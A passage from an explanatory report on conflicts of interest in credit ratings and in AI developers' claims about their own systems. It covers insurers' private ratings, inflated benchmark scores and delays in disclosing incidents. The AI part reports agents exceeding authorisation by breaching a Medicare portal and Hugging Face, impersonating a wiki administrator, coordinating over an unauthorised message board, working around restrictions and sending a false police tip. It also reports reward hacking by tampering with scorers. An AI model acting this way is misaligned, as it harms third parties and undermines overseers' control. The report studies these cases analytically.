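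In 2015, S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. The Justice Department said S&P had admitted facts that made its "unlawful role" clear, but PBS reported that the settlement did not require S&P to admit wrongdoing. In 2017, Moody's settled with the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for nearly $864 million. Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law. Both companies agreed to statements of fact, which are good evidence of what happened in the cases described but not of how common such conduct was.

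S&P's statement in the Justice Department's *Annex 1* describes how business concerns affected an update of S&P's CDO model. In 2004 the head of its global CDO group wanted the update to have little effect on deals with assets below investment grade. For investment-grade deals, he wanted results two or three notches better, to increase S&P's market share. He opposed a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would lose S&P business. He also designed a table of default rates, partly for business reasons, and told staff to test it with customers, but S&P never adopted it. In July 2005 an investment bank complained that the new version would make S&P less competitive on pools of lower-rated assets, and S&P slowed the release.

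Moody's acknowledged that in 2004 it began using a more lenient standard than its published one for some Aaa CDO tranches, according to the Justice Department. It extended the practice to all Aaa CDO tranches in 2005. In 2006 it formally authorised this standard, or an even more lenient one, for all Aaa structured securities. Many arrangers and issuers knew about the change, but Moody's did not publish it for the general market. A mistaken forecast of house prices doesn't explain why many buyers were unaware of a looser standard that sellers knew about.

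Moody's also admitted to something that looks more like neglect. From 2001 its mortgage group used a tool that did not calculate expected losses for tranches below Aaa, although its ratings were supposed to measure them. The tool was designed to reproduce an earlier model's ratings. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check showed the ratings were "4 notches off". An agency could make this mistake without wanting to favour anyone, though it might have checked sooner if generous ratings had been driving clients away.

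The most damaging part of S&P's statement concerns 2007, when its analysts could already see mortgages failing. On February 7, surveillance staff recommended publicly warning of possible downgrades to tranches from about 30 mortgage deals. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new deals chose 18 tranches from 11 deals. The head of mortgage surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were preventing downgrades because they feared losing business.

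In June, S&P's analysts re-ran its 18,000 subprime ratings and found that in the average tranche rated BBB or lower, seriously overdue loans already exceeded the protection against losses. On July 10, S&P warned that it might downgrade 612 classes of subprime securities. Between the February recommendations and that warning, S&P kept issuing and confirming ratings on CDOs that held large amounts of these securities, without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected.

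## Would ratings be accurate if someone else paid or chose the agency?

Changing who pays would make ratings accurate only if the new payer wants accurate ratings, and some investors don't. US life insurers own hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds with private letter ratings. They often pay for these ratings themselves, but they benefit from a high grade because it lets them hold less capital. Three studies from 2026 found that these ratings were too generous, though their results differ on how much and for which bonds. A public body could choose the agency instead, but governments have hardly tried this.

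### Reforms that left the payer alone

US law gave the agencies a lot of protection before the 2008 crisis. They had successfully presented ratings as mere opinions, and a 2006 law kept their exemption from liability, according to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Congress responded to the agencies' failures with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Partnoy (2017) discusses in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*

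The Act made it easier for investors to sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it rated. It required agencies to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy, and told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. A separate SEC rule made banks that arrange structured products share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish their own ratings, though they would earn no fee for doing so.

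The Act also ended an exemption that had protected agencies when issuers quoted their ratings in a prospectus. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required the prospectuses of some asset-backed securities to include ratings, so issuers could no longer sell these securities publicly. SEC staff then agreed not to enforce the requirement.

The European Union put rating agencies under direct supervision, and in 2013 it gave investors and issuers the right to sue them for gross negligence. It also required two agencies to rate each structured product, and made issuers of the most complex products change agencies periodically.

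The threat of lawsuits can make agencies stricter without making them more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that after Dodd-Frank, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An agency that fears being sued over generous ratings can protect itself by lowering all its ratings.

In May 2010 the Senate voted for a more radical change, proposed by Senator Al Franken, under which a public board would have assigned an agency to give each structured product its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won their business with generous ratings. The board would have had to judge which agencies deserved more work, which is difficult when so few bonds default. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC never adopted it, and issuers still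 choose and pay for most ratings.

### What a high grade is worth to an insurer

Some US regulators may no longer rely on ratings, but state insurance regulators still do, as Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) explain in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*. The states coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A private letter rating counts the same as a public one when calculating a life insurer's capital requirement.

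The table shows the basic requirement for a $100 million bond, before adjustments for things like diversification. The 2021 switch to 20 grades raised the requirement for bonds at the bottom of each old group.

| Rating | Capital before the 2021 reform | Capital after |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
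| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Suppose a bond deserves BB+ and yields one percentage point more than a typical BBB bond. If an agency rates it BBB, two notches too high, the insurer needs about half as much capital as it would at BB+ and still earns an extra $1 million a year. It can pay the spare capital out to its owners or use it to grow. The insurer loses money if the bond defaults, so it has good reason to find out the true risk, but much less reason to want its regulator to know. If the insurer fails, its policyholders may bear some of the loss.

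Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. Most of these ratings come from three smaller agencies: KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential.

Private letter ratings don't reliably show what happens when investors pay instead of issuers, because it is unclear who pays for them. Drexler and Polacek say investors do, but KBRA discloses that issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters all pay it for ratings. The insurer's interest in the rating is clearer than how much of the fee it pays.

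### Which insurers turned to private ratings

The 2021 reform raised capital requirements much more for some insurers than for others, which makes it possible to test why insurers wanted these ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures each insurer's increase by applying the new rules to the bonds it already held at the end of 2020. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in an insurer's average requirement was associated with a rise of 0.77 percentage points in the share of its bonds with private ratings, compared with an average share of only about 1.6% beforehand. The response was strongest among insurers with little spare capital.

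The affected insurers bought more bonds with private ratings, whether those bonds were publicly or privately placed. They did not shift towards privately placed bonds with public ratings, so a general preference for private lending doesn't explain the change. A wish for confidentiality doesn't easily explain it either, since insurers that lost from the reform had no obvious reason to value confidentiality more than those that gained.

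Drexler and Polacek also found that the insurers hit hardest by the reform used private ratings more. Among large insurers, the effect was visible by 2018, soon after the NAIC proposed the new requirements, peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. In the data of Gschossmann and colleagues, however, which begin at the end of 2020, the effect was still growing at the end of 2024. Drexler and Polacek suggest that the effect they found faded because the NAIC began requiring insurers to submit the agency's written reasons for each private rating. If an insurer can't supply them, the NAIC may treat the bond as if it were rated roughly CCC, which would require the insurer to hold $23.8 million of capital against a $100 million bond.

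### Higher yields, and some extra defaults

Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds yielded an average of 126 basis points (1.26 percentage points) more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features. This is about the difference in yield between publicly rated A- and BBB- bonds, which are three notches apart. The gap was 222 basis points for publicly issued corporate bonds but only 59 for privately placed ones, the most common kind of privately rated bond in the sample.

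A higher yield doesn't prove that a rating is inflated, because investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and ratings don't measure how easily a bond can be sold. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked at defaults, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the regulators' lowest category. By this measure, 64 privately rated and 172 publicly rated bonds defaulted between 2021 and 2025, although the sample contained several times as many publicly rated bonds.

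Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than other bonds with the same rating and similar features, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Historically, 0.51% of BBB bonds and 1.17% of BBB- bonds have defaulted within three years, so the extra risk is equivalent to about one notch. When the researchers split the sample at BBB+, they found a difference of 1.3 points in the better-rated half, which they equate to three notches, and no difference in the other half.

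Extra default risk and illiquidity would together explain roughly 104 of the 126 basis points in the yield gap. In the sample, the step from BBB to BBB- added 57 basis points to a bond's yield. Drexler and Polacek also estimated that if insurers sold all their holdings of a privately rated issue, buyers would require a yield about 47 basis points higher than for a publicly rated issue. The split between default risk and illiquidity is approximate, and the private rating may itself make a bond harder to sell, because other investors can't see it or don't trust it.

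Once the researchers controlled for a bond's yield, a private rating no longer predicted a higher chance of default. Insurers seem to have demanded about the right extra interest for risks that the ratings understated. This suggests the ratings did not mislead the buyers, though they may have misled the regulators who used them to set capital requirements.

### The same issuer, with two kinds of rating

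Simple comparisons can hide inflated ratings because private ratings are more common among risky borrowers. Privately rated bonds have higher average capital requirements than publicly rated ones, which makes the agencies look strict. Gschossmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing bonds from the same issuer in the same year.

In that comparison, the capital requirement for a privately rated bond was lower by 1.94% of the bond's value, roughly the difference between the requirements for BBB+ and BB+ bonds. When an existing bond switched from a public to a private rating, its requirement fell by a similar amount. Yet publicly and privately rated bonds from the same issuer had similar yields, so investors apparently did not think the privately rated ones were safer.

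A few very generous ratings of weak bonds could produce much of the 1.94% average, because capital requirements rise steeply at the bottom of the scale. The average therefore doesn't mean that agencies inflate most private ratings by three notches. Switches from public to private ratings were also rare, at about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds a year, and insurers had a reason to seek them where they expected a better grade.

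Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that inflated ratings account for about half of the apparent fall in portfolio risk among the insurers most affected by the 2021 reform. The reform gave insurers a reason to hold safer bonds, but it also made generous ratings more valuable.

### Twice the credit losses at the same grade

The third study, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, used impairments instead of defaults. An insurer records an impairment when it writes down a bond because it no longer expects to recover the full cost. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. This implied that private ratings were two to three notches too high, and that a private BBB was about as risky as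 a public BB+ or BB.

Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often, even though these bonds had more impairments. When bonds moved from the NAIC's own grading to a private rating, their grades rose more than four times as often as they fell. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

In a reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) point out that an insurer can impair a bond that never defaults, and that the study counts a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. The data also don't identify which agency rated each bond, so they can't show whether a particular agency was at fault. KBRA and Morningstar say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings.

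The distinction between impairments and defaults matters, but it doesn't account for the whole result, because Drexler and Polacek found a gap with a different measure. Their measure may even understate the problem, since a private agency's rating usually determines a bond's regulatory category, and an agency that is slow to downgrade could keep a failing bond out of the lowest category.

The two studies differ on which bonds are affected. Cox and colleagues say that Li, Oh and Ricciardi's strongest evidence comes from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, but Drexler and Polacek found the gap among better-rated bonds. Both studies rely on small numbers of failures during fairly calm years, and credit losses were below 1% even for privately rated assets. The evidence that some private ratings are inflated is therefore stronger than the evidence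 about which ones are.

KBRA's best argument is that the effect is small. Li, Oh and Ricciardi calculated the missing capital by lowering every private rating by two notches, including ratings they had little evidence were inflated. Even so, the result is about $4 billion by KBRA's reading, or 0.5% of the capital of the US life insurance industry. An error of that size would not threaten the industry as a whole. But the bonds are unevenly distributed, and Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers with more than half of their bonds rated in private letters at the end of 2024. Losses could also be much larger in a recession, as they were for mortgage securities.

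### The regulators' withdrawn study

In an earlier comparison by the NAIC, private ratings were about 2.7 notches higher than the grades from the NAIC's valuation office, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The sample was 109 securities that the office had graded and that later received a private rating.

In December 2024, Fitch used these results in a report criticizing smaller agencies. KBRA objected that Fitch was trying to enter the same market, and that the sample covered only 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities. NAIC (2025) removed the study from its website on May 15, saying that it needed editing to clarify the analysis and that others could misconstrue or misuse its information. KBRA says the NAIC had retracted the study months before Fitch's report, which conflicts with the date on the NAIC's notice. By June 2026 the NAIC had not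 published a new version.

The sample is small, but the bigger problem is how the securities got into it. An insurer satisfied with the NAIC's grade has little reason to pay for another, so the sample probably contains an unusually high number of bonds on which the agency and the NAIC disagreed. The 2.7-notch figure therefore can't be applied to all private ratings. But if insurers replaced the NAIC's grades mainly where an agency would give them a better one, then these investors were shopping for ratings.

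### A limited power to reject ratings

An NAIC rule with a start date of January 1, 2026 lets state regulators contest a rating they consider unreasonable. It is somewhat unclear when regulators could start using this power. KBRA wrote in June 2026 that its introduction had been delayed, but Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC listed it among its recent or upcoming improvements in a September letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

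The process begins when a regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff flags a rating. If an NAIC committee agrees that the rating looks unreasonable, insurers that own the bond have 45 days to supply information, and the NAIC can extend this to 90. The NAIC's valuation office then analyses the bond and discusses it with the insurers. If the committee's grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, a group of state regulators votes on whether to reject the agency's rating. After a rejection, the insurer can use another approved agency's rating if the bond has one. Otherwise, the NAIC's grade applies.

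The three-notch threshold protects agencies from losing a rating over an honest difference of opinion, but it allows substantial inflation. The BB+ bond with a BBB rating in the earlier example would pass, even though the error halves its capital requirement. If the average private rating is one or two notches too high, most inflated ratings will fall below the threshold. Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, say regulators expect to use the power only in the most egregious cases. The NAIC is also developing a way to vet the agencies themselves. At present, an agency that applies for approval only has to be registered with the SEC.

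### When the user does not want accuracy

Before 1974, S&P's subscribers had a clear reason to prefer an accurate rating to a generous one. They could use the ratings to decide which bonds to buy and what to pay for them, so an inflated rating could cost them money. A life insurer is also an investor, but it has no such clear reason, because it uses a private letter rating mainly to meet a capital requirement and can assess the risk itself.

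Egan-Jones has worked for both kinds of customer. When it sold ratings to subscribers, its coverage of a company seemed to make S&P's ratings more responsive to risk. It now issues many private letter ratings, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel Bonsall and others that found that its ratings were more optimistically biased. The evidence covers different periods and bonds, so it doesn't establish that the change in customers caused the optimism. But it makes it hard to argue that an agency is reliable simply because investors pay it.

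Secrecy may also contribute. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which informative market prices encourage agencies to be accurate by making their errors easier to see. Few outsiders can compare a private letter rating with a market price. According to Credit Benchmark, a firm that sells credit data, Li, Oh and Ricciardi found no gap in impairments where a bond also had a public rating. KBRA objects that very few bonds had both kinds of rating. Publishing ratings would probably help, but it isn't enough on its own, since the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 were public.

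If regulators chose the assessor, insurers couldn't shop for favorable ratings, but regulators can have reasons to be lenient too. Marc Rowan, the chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that states may be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers. Apollo owns a large life insurer, so it has an interest in how states treat its competitors, but states do have the incentive he describes.

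Regulators could also rely more on bond yields, which the NAIC's rule already lets them consider when they contest a rating. An insurer may be able to get a better rating by going to another agency, but it would have to accept less interest to make a risky bond's yield look like a safe one's. Yields are an imperfect substitute for ratings because they also reflect illiquidity and can jump in a panic. They would work best for finding ratings that need a closer look.

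## Is there evidence that AI developers' claims about their own systems are biased?

There is some evidence of bias, mainly in the capability scores that developers report. In the best-documented case, an independent tester got less than half the score that the developer had announced, probably because the developer had tested a more powerful setup than the one it later sold. Developers have published a lot of unflattering information about the risks of their own systems, but often months late. There is too little evidence to tell whether their forecasts of AI progress are biased.

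### What a developer gains from each claim

Developers usually measure a system's capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. High scores attract customers and investors, so a developer has a reason to overstate them. It also has a reason to understate risks, because a reassuring assessment lets it release the system sooner. These incentives can conflict when a skill is dangerous. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, is both a selling point and a reason to restrict access.

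The incentives are less clear for forecasts. Predicting rapid progress can help a company raise money, but may also lead governments to regulate it. Warnings about future systems can frighten customers, or make the company's products sound powerful and its managers responsible. The people giving these warnings may also simply believe them. A forecast's direction is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecaster's interests influenced it.

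### OpenAI's o3 and the 25% score

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced maths problems. No other available model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 and reported on April 18, 2025, that it scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

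Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results. OpenAI may have used 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.7 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power for each answer, better supporting software or an easier set of problems. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark, also found that the public o3 differed from the version it had tested before release.

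OpenAI disclosed some of this. Chen said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 used a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to the performance of the one customers could buy four months later.

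Epoch was not completely independent of OpenAI either. Epoch said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and admitted that it had not explained this clearly enough. Epoch still published a score that embarrassed OpenAI, but one case doesn't show that a developer's funding never matters.

### Publishing the best of ten

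Developers can also improve their scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. An undisclosed policy let a few companies test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model.

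Part of such a gain is real, because some versions are better than others. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 60 points, and users' votes add random errors with a standard deviation of 25. The highest of ten measured scores will be about 100 points above the average version's true score. About 85 of those points come from choosing a better version, and the other 15 from luck. If all ten versions were equally good, luck alone would make the highest score about 38 points too high. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a developer could gain an advantage by submitting several copies of the same model.

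Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result is similar to rating shopping by bond issuers. Retesting the published version would remove the part of its score that came from luck, but it would not reveal how many other versions the developer had tried.

### Launch claims in 2026

Outside tests have supported some recent claims better than others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model the world's most intelligent and said it led in fields including software engineering. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, ranked Astra first overall with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But in software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra may have led on the software tests OpenAI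 chose to publish.

The overall ranking also depends on which index is used. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that Fable 5.1 still ranked ahead of Astra on another independent index, from Artificial Analysis, on September 4. When the leading models are this close, a developer can often find a respectable index on which it comes first.

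Anthropic has published scores on the Remote Labor Index for a competitor's model alongside its own. The index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how many real freelance projects an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can complete to an acceptable standard. The best agent at the time completed 2.5%. The table compares the index's own later results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with those published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

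| Who published the results | Anthropic's Fable | Anthropic's Opus | OpenAI's GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index, July 2026 | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | about 21% (Opus 5.5) | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The July results are for older models, so they can't confirm the November ones. But Anthropic's figures don't look tilted against OpenAI. Fable's score was 2.5 times that of OpenAI's model in the index's own results and about twice as high in Anthropic's. OpenAI's score also grew by the largest proportion between the two sets of results. An unfair test could still have hidden an even larger improvement by OpenAI.

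Anyone repeating the test would need to know how much each agent could spend and who judged its work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that even the index's own July test allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 cost more to run. It also reports that, compared with human judges, automated judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by nearly three times and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5 times. A developer that relied on automated judges could therefore publish a much higher score without intending to mislead.

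Independent testers also have to make choices that can greatly change a result. Anthropic's safeguards make Fable 5 refuse some science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Vals AI passed those questions to an older Anthropic model, the combined system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56%, but the model's overall score on the firm's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A chemist and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which method is fairer.

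Even a reproducible score may make a system look more useful than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks from their own institute, Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, Hong reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

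Hong and her co-authors give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. The benchmarks may also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. These problems can make every developer's results look better, so comparing developers would not reveal them.

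The known disagreements also don't show how large the average bias is, because journalists are more likely to report a retest that contradicts a developer's claim than one that supports it. To estimate the average, researchers would have to choose a set of launch claims in advance and retest all of them on the versions that customers can use.

### Months between an incident and its disclosure

Developers usually learn of a system's misbehaviour before anyone else, so outsiders depend on them to report it. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. One OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not find out until September. *Information Age* reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

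In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that they began impersonating one of the site's administrators on May 26. The incident became public only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months.

Anthropic has had similar problems. In July it disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later judged the behaviour misaligned, but narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. It also published evidence that made the incidents look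 worse. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

On October 9 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. In most of these cases, its Claude models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the actions happened during the company's internal use of Claude rather than in tests. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to *Fortune* and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

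A long delay in disclosing an incident doesn't prove that the developer was hiding it, because the developer may not have noticed it at first. Suppose an agent breaks into a website on June 1, and the developer finds out on August 15 and tells the owner on August 20. The developer was slow to detect the problem but quick to report it. If it had found out on June 5 and still waited until August 20, the same total delay would be much stronger evidence of concealment. Judging developers fairly therefore requires knowing when each incident happened, when the developer found out and when it told those affected.

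Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A developer that searches its records carefully will find more cases than one that doesn't look, and so may appear less safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, faced a similar problem when it measured how often models cheated in its tests. Its automated monitor could miss some cases, so it described its figures as lower bounds.

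Evaluators with no product to sell can also fail to contain the AI agents they test. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

Outside investigators can check a developer's claims if the developer gives them access. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), stated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

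OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. But it invited them back twice, once to give them a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI's control over access did not prevent unflattering findings, but the investigators couldn't judge whether the company had missed or played down earlier incidents.

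### A safety tester that works for developers

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores it. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

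Gray Swan has financial and personal ties to the companies it assesses. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million from investors including Wing Venture Capital, Madrona and Samsung Next, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan also helps Google DeepMind test models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one of Gray Swan's contests. According to his website, Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and sits on the board of OpenAI, where he chairs the safety and security committee.

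These ties don't explain the rankings very well. Google DeepMind is also a client and a sponsor, yet one Google model had a cheating rate almost 80 times that of OpenAI's best. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would make it harder to leave out results that embarrass a client. But Kolter's role at OpenAI is a closer tie than an ordinary contract, and the tests are Gray Swan's own. The company keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them, which also makes the items harder for outsiders to check.

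Even without favouritism, Gray Swan's clients could rank higher because they have learned from its earlier tests. Those lessons may have made their models safer in general, or only better at this type of test, in which case the ranking would overstate their safety. An independent laboratory could find out which is true by testing the same models on new scenarios.

OpenAI's own results are also favourable, though for a different behaviour and an earlier model. It built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance in a test of reasonable size, but 0% doesn't mean the behaviour has disappeared. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as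 about 3%. For an agent used a million times a day, that would mean 30,000 incidents a day.

### When developers publish bad news

Some developers have acted on unfavourable results to their own disadvantage. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks earlier in the year.

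If OpenAI consistently ignored its own risk assessments, it would not have shelved the model. This is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement because delaying a product costs money, although this delay may not have been very expensive, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standards are strict enough. In 2006, S&P downgraded some mortgage securities while rating many others too generously.

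In October 2026, Google DeepMind made a more modest claim than one might have expected. It reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

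Both statements could be true. Suppose AI agents take over half of a laboratory's experiments, but its computers still limit how many it can run. AI will then have contributed to half of the discoveries without speeding them up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about more recent work. Still, each statement would have suited a different audience. Investors may like to hear that AI is improving itself, while regulators may worry that it will do so faster than people can control. The October report's modest account of capability was also reassuring about risk, so it can't simply count as a statement against the company's interests.

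An outside measurement would help. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), METR published a third-party report on November 5, before Anthropic's launch that month, assessing how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

### A fair test of developers' forecasts

These statements are about present progress, so they do not adequately test whether people at AI companies make biased forecasts. To test that, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of predictions by people at these companies with that of outsiders who answered the same questions on the same date. A few famous predictions that turned out right or wrong would not be enough, because people tend to remember the most striking ones.

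The questions should ask for the probability of a specific event by a fixed date, such as an agent completing 60% of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. If forecasters instead name the year they expect an event to happen, early scoring will be misleading. By January 2028, a prediction of 2027 can already have failed, but nobody can yet say that a prediction of 2035 was too early. Forecasters who named the earliest years would have the most recorded failures, even if those who named later years eventually turned out to be just as wrong.

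The researcher can then measure optimism about progress as:

average bias = average forecast probability − share of events that happened

Suppose insiders give 20 events an average probability of 60%, outsiders give them 40%, and nine (45%) happen. The insiders were too high by 15 percentage points and the outsiders too low by 5. But if the insiders' probabilities were right and the events were independent, the standard error of the share that happened would be about 11 points, so a 15-point error could easily be chance. With 80 events, the standard error would be about 5.5 points. The events would not be independent, however, because one unexpected advance in training could bring many of them forward at once. Researchers would therefore need forecasts from several years, just as they need more than one recession to judge stock analysts.

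An average difference between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts would not show its cause. Insiders know about unreleased models, which should make their forecasts more accurate, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company. Comparing each insider's forecasts for their own company with their forecasts for its competitors would control for general optimism. Comparing insiders' public statements with their anonymous forecasts would also help. If the same people gave rapid progress a much higher probability when speaking to investors, a sincere belief in it would not explain the difference.

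## Which lessons from finance apply to AI developers and their evaluators?

Most of the pressures that pushed analysts and rating agencies towards bias also exist in AI. Developers gain from favourable results, write many of their own safety standards, and usually choose and pay their outside evaluators. But researchers could measure the bias in finance because there were independent forecasters with much the same information as the conflicted ones, and regular results to compare the forecasts with. AI has few such evaluators, and a reassuring estimate of a rare catastrophe may go untested for decades. The financial evidence is therefore a better guide to where bias is likely than to how large it is.

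### More like earnings guidance than a share tip

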